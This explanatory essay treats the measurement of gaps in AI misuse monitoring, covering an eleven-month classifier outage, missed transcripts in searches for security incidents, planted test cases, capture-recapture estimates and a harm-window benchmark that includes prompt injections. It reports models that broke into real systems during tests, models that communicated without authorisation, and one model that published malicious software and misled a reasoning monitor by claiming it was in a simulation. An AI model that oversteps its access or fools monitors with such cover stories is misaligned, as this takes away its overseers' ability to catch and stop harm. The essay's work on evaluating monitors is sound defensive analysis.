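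A share of this size deters very little misuse by itself. It gives an unflagged conversation a 1 in 5,000 chance of review, whereas the police in Rajasthan stopped about 13% of the vehicles that passed their checkpoints. It would mainly deter people who plan long campaigns or whose accounts would be hard to replace.

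## How can an operator tell what its monitoring misses?

If a monitor raises no alerts for a month, there may have been no misuse, the monitor may have examined too little traffic, or it may have stopped working. The operator can't tell which from the lack of alerts alone.

The more sensitive a monitor is, the more it matters whether it is running. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 50% chance that a campaign took place last month, and its monitor detects 99% of such campaigns. If the monitor was certainly running, a month without alerts lowers the chance of a campaign to about 1%. If there is a 5% chance that somebody switched it off by mistake, the same month without alerts lowers the chance only to about 5.6%, and more than four-fifths of that remaining chance comes from cases where the monitor was off.

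Evidence from outside the logs can be just as ambiguous. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that the firms it pays to watch closed online forums had found no universal jailbreaks (ones that work on nearly any forbidden question). It added that it was hard to know whether there were none or the firms had failed to get into the right forums.

### Eleven months without flags

A monitoring fault went unnoticed on Anthropic's contractor platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting had disabled both the biological-weapons classifiers and the logging of their flags. It affected about 133 million exchanges, and reviewers received no flags.

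A working screen regularly produces false alarms, so their absence suggests a fault. At the 0.05% flag rate of Anthropic's newest classifiers, the contractor platforms would have produced about 66,500 flags, or 200 a day. The older classifiers may have had a different rate, but zero flags would have been suspicious at any plausible rate. If a platform normally produces 10 flags a day, the chance of a day with none is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. An operator that compared flag counts across platforms could have noticed the fault almost immediately.

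When Anthropic later scanned the stored transcripts, 62 of the 1,197 flagged ones came from neither its own teams nor red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the safeguards). According to The Next Web, staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of this check. Anthropic acknowledges that someone planning an attack could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors, and that person's harmful questions would have looked like work. There were 378 such transcripts. If a random sample of 30 contains no misuse, then at 95% confidence, up to 34 of the 378 could still be misuse.

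Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it expects weapons work to need sustained help. But one contractor could have held many short conversations, and a scan for harmful messages is poor at finding a project split into harmless-looking questions.

The company also concluded that "other, similar issues unknown to us" had become more likely, and retroactively raised its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". thezvi agrees that such undiscovered faults are the main worry, and notes how long such mistakes last and how much traffic they affect.

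### The search of 481 million transcripts

A monitor can also miss cases because the operator never ran it on the records that contain them. Anthropic's 2026 search for security incidents is an example, though it examined how models behaved during tests, not misuse by customers. The first search found three break-ins to real systems, but it covered only the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test.

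Anthropic later explained that it had used an AI agent for this search because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly, and that the search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while preparing records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026.

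Survey statisticians call this problem *undercoverage*, which means the list used to draw a sample leaves out part of the population. The missing transcripts had no chance of selection, so reading the listed ones more carefully would not have helped.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

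The wider search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked, but a search that detected only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. The evidence is also weaker because the people who designed the search knew what those incidents looked like.

In a letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, points out that the earliest of the first three incidents went unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. He argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January incident, which Anthropic had not yet disclosed when Casar wrote, took about seven months to find.

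Casar also describes an incident in which, by OpenAI's account, one of its teams saw its models communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated the observation. An operator may therefore hear nothing even when a monitor raises an alert, because the alert never reaches anyone who would act on it.

### Planting test cases

An operator can find out what its monitor misses most directly by planting misuse and seeing whether anyone notices. The simplest test is a fixed prompt that the screen should always flag, which shows whether the screen is running. If a working screen flags this prompt 95% of the time, it would miss three in a row by chance only once in 8,000 sets of three tries. An operator that sent the prompt through every platform three times a day would usually discover within a day that a screen had stopped running.

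Anthropic already did something similar in February 2026. It regularly sent identical test prompts to its own platform and to Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and checked that its classifiers blocked the same content on each. It did not list the contractor platforms among the places it tested, and planted cases can reveal faults only in the places where they are planted.

Operators can measure sensitivity with more realistic cases. According to *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic and OpenAI both test the monitoring of their internal AI agents with *synthetic attacks*, transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a monitor should flag. GovAI objects that Anthropic reports the share of these transcripts that the monitor flags, but not the share that reaches a human reviewer after later filters.

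The share of planted cases that lead to action can be much smaller than the share the monitor flags. If a monitor flags 90% of planted cases, the filters keep half of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of what they receive, only 36% lead to action. The losses at Anthropic's second stage show that this is a realistic concern. Anthropic also found that human reviewers of its training environments had sometimes dismissed correct automatic flags as false alarms.

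GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time from attack to detection. It adds that these figures mean little unless the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

An operator can test its monitors realistically by running them on past incidents. Anthropic did this with the incidents it had found. The classifiers that ship with its Fable 5 model would have blocked the three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, but a new offline monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning, would have missed the most serious one. In that case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software to a public repository while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this explanation. Someone misusing a model could mislead a monitor with a cover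 story in the same way.

Three hundred planted conversations that imitate Campaign B count as only one test, because they share one disguise. If a monitor catches every planted campaign, the number needed to show a given sensitivity with 95% confidence is

number of planted campaigns = ln 0.05 / ln(sensitivity).

It takes 29 campaigns without a miss to show a sensitivity of at least 90%, and 299 to show 99%.

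Hired testers can find faults that a fixed set of cases would not. ai.rud.is reports that a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which the company has since fixed. These findings don't show what share of real attempts would get past the monitoring.

### Adding simulated campaigns to real data

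Health agencies can't plant an epidemic, so they test their detectors by adding simulated cases to disease counts. An AI operator can do the same with old logs:

1. It takes a stretch of real counts, such as daily flags on one subject over the past year.
2. It picks a random start date and adds the extra flags a campaign would cause, such as 10 a day for 30 days.
3. It runs the detector on the altered counts and records whether and when it raises an alarm.
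4. It repeats this with many start dates, and with campaigns of other sizes and lengths.

This test includes the weekends, product launches and clumps of flags in real traffic, which the formulas for cumulative detectors leave out. The operator should also run the detector on the unaltered counts. If the detector raises an alarm in 80% of the altered periods but also in 30% of the same periods without the added campaign, many of the apparent successes would have happened anyway.

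To test a monitor that judges accounts or groups, the operator has to insert whole conversations into a copy of the logs, with believable accounts, payment details and times. Old logs may also contain real campaigns that nobody has found. These raise the baseline, which makes the detector look worse than it is, or trigger alarms that the operator wrongly counts as false.

### Comparing two channels

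Planted cases measure how well a monitor finds the misuse its testers imagined. *Capture–recapture* uses real cases instead. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see how many fish in a second catch carry marks. For misuse, the two catches are lists of campaigns from separate detection channels. If the channels find *n*₁ and *n*₂ campaigns, and *m* campaigns are on both lists,

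estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose that in one year the fictitious operator's screen leads reviewers to 60 campaigns. Victims, security firms and other AI companies report 20, and the screen had also found 12 of these, or 60%. If it found 60% of all campaigns, the total was 60 / 0.6 = 100. The screen and the outside reports together identified 68 different campaigns, so about 32 remain undiscovered. The estimate is rough because the overlap is only 12 campaigns, and a 95% interval for the total runs from about 70 to 125.

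The formula assumes that the channels are independent, meaning that outsiders are as likely to report a campaign the screen misses as one it catches. This is often false, because careless campaigns are easy for everyone to notice. Suppose there are 80 careless campaigns and 200 well-disguised ones. The screen catches 75% of the careless campaigns and none of the others, while outsiders report 20% of the careless ones and 2% of the others. On average, the screen still catches 60 campaigns, outsiders still report 20, and 12 are still found by both. The estimate is therefore still 100, but the true total is 280.

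Dependence can also push the estimate up. If the operator closes a campaign's accounts as soon as the screen catches it, there may be no victim to report it. If this prevented half of the 12 overlapping reports, outsiders would report 14 campaigns with an overlap of 6, and the estimate would rise to 140. The estimate also rises if the operator fails to recognise that two reports concern the same campaign. Overlooking four of the original 12 matches would give an estimate of 150.

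GovAI's criticism of OpenAI is about the same assumption. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. In the formula, complete overlap means that the monitor missed nothing. But as GovAI points out, this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. Two monitors that read the same text and fail to detect misuse behind the same cover story would also overlap, because they would miss the same cases.

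### Auditing what the screen ignored

Random review is independent of the screen by design, because a conversation's chance of being drawn doesn't depend on whether the screen flagged it. If reviewers find 20 cases of misuse in a random sample of all traffic and the screen had flagged 19 of them, the screen's estimated sensitivity is 95%, and the operator can be 95% confident that its true sensitivity is at least 78%.

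Finding 20 cases is the difficult part. On the fictitious service, where 20,000 random reviews turn up one case every five days on average, finding that many would take the whole review budget for 100 days.

Auditing only unflagged traffic doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 unflagged conversations a day for 150 days and find no misuse. By the rule of three, there could still be about 100 unflagged misuse conversations a day. The screen correctly flags 95 a day, so its sensitivity could be as low as 49%. Showing that its sensitivity is at least 90% would take about 2.8 million reviews with no misuse found. Even at the screen's true sensitivity of 95%, a sample that large would probably contain at least one missed case.

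The audits can still expose large blind spots, and the reviewers' instructions affect which ones they find. thezvi suggests that monitors also look for anything they do not understand, since a strange result often comes before a discovery. In a random audit, reviewers could flag conversations they do not understand, even when these match no known kind of misuse.

### Campaigns, delay and harm

To judge whether it stops campaigns in time, an operator can measure the share of campaigns it catches, the detection delay, and the harm done before detection. The share of harmful conversations that a screen flags is a poor guide to this. All three measures should come with the number of false alarms, since a monitor that flags everything catches every campaign immediately.

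Suppose one monitor catches 90% of campaigns, but after 80% of the harm has happened, and another catches 60% of them after 10% of the harm has happened. If the campaigns are equally harmful, the first monitor prevents 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of the harm and the second prevents 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%.

Average detection delays can mislead if they leave out missed campaigns. A monitor that catches only one campaign in ten, always after one day, has an average delay of one day. A monitor that catches every campaign in an average of five days looks slower but is far better. An operator can correct for this by counting the full length of each missed campaign as its delay. If campaigns last 30 days, the first monitor's average rises to 27.1 days, while the second's stays at 5.

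The time an operator takes to deal with misuse also depends on when the count starts. In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get access to models they were not supposed to use. The Next Web reports that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the access had been open for several weeks. The 90 minutes measure only the company's response, while the several weeks include the time when its monitoring could have detected the access.

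An operator that measures harm separately can see how little late detection can achieve. Each test run in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. In the Mythos 5 incident, 15 systems installed the malicious package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. When Anthropic found the incidents, it could notify those affected but could no longer prevent the intrusions.

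### The harm window

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* measures whether a monitor's first flag comes at the right time. Its roughly 6,200 transcripts include harmful tasks that a user has split into steps, and *prompt injections*, in which someone hides a harmful instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email.

Each harmful transcript has a *harm window*, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when it completes the harmful goal. In one example, an agent commits at message 25 to sending a password-stealing email. It then collects the passwords, logs in, and, at message 68, sends the stolen data to the attacker. A first flag anywhere from message 25 to message 68 gets full credit. A first flag on message 1 would be too early, and one on message 71 would be too late.

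The table gives results for four monitors built on Google's Gemma 4 model, each allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. The researchers chose the best alarm threshold for each measure, so the two figures for each kind of attack can come from different thresholds.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Split tasks flagged | Flagged in the window | Injections flagged | Flagged in the window |
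|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation; judges what the tasks add up to | 96% | 17% | could not meet the 10% limit | could not meet the 10% limit |
| Whole conversation; judges the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotations that another model call selects | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

The monitor that flagged the most split tasks had the worst timing, mostly because it tended to flag the user's message just before the agent acted. It was also little better than guessing at detecting prompt injection. A good score on one kind of misuse is therefore weak evidence of a good score on another, so an operator needs planted cases of each kind it cares about.

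The metric fits real-time blocking better than offline monitoring. A reviewer who finds a campaign after it has achieved its first goal may still protect later victims, but the benchmark gives no credit for that. It also gives the same credit for a flag at message 26 as for one at message 68, although the agent steals the passwords in between. For offline monitoring, a more informative metric would record how much of the harm had already happened by the first flag.

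The scores are probably optimistic. When the researchers set the alarm thresholds using separate data, the share of split tasks flagged in the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average. A single model wrote all the agents' actions and simulated the tools' replies. Language models also marked where the harm began in the split tasks, and in a check of 40 transcripts, two models agreed on the exact message only 67.5% of the time. Each attack takes place within one conversation, so the benchmark can't measure how well a monitor would find Campaign B or C.

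### Is offline monitoring worth the effort?

Anthropic has given two assessments of offline monitoring that seem to conflict. By February 2026, it had de-emphasised the method for biological and chemical weapons because it was not "actionable enough to prioritize". It relied mainly on real-time classifiers, along with outside intelligence and rewards of up to $45,000 for reports of new universal jailbreaks.

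The February report does not explain what made offline monitoring hard to act on. One possible reason is that Anthropic was already slower than it had hoped at fixing the jailbreaks that paid testers reported. If fixing jailbreaks was the slowest step, finding more of them would have helped little.

Anthropic soon changed its position. By April, it had finished an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards, and in June it began to require retention to look for attacks across many requests. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* quotes Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, as saying that unusual activity is much easier to detect over hours or days, and that OpenAI had reached the same conclusion.

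These positions do not directly contradict each other. The February decision was about looking for biological and chemical jailbreaks. The later argument relies mainly on hacking, extortion and stolen keys, where a finding leads to an obvious action, such as revoking the key. The models had also become more capable by then.

The positions on biological misuse are harder to reconcile. In February, Anthropic expected slow projects from non-experts, which analysis across requests should be best at finding. Its new system for business customers looks for attempts to develop biological capabilities as well as cyberattacks. Anthropic has therefore either changed its mind about biology or found a more useful method, but it has published no detection figures that would show which. Its public evidence is stronger for stolen keys, where it has reported detecting real cases.

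The contractor gap is an argument against the February decision. When Anthropic published that report, the fault had gone unnoticed for about nine months. The later scan flagged an average of 109 transcripts a month on platforms where the real-time classifiers had recorded nothing. A monthly offline scan that did not depend on the same setting would probably have revealed the fault in its first month, even if none of the flagged conversations led Anthropic to close an account.
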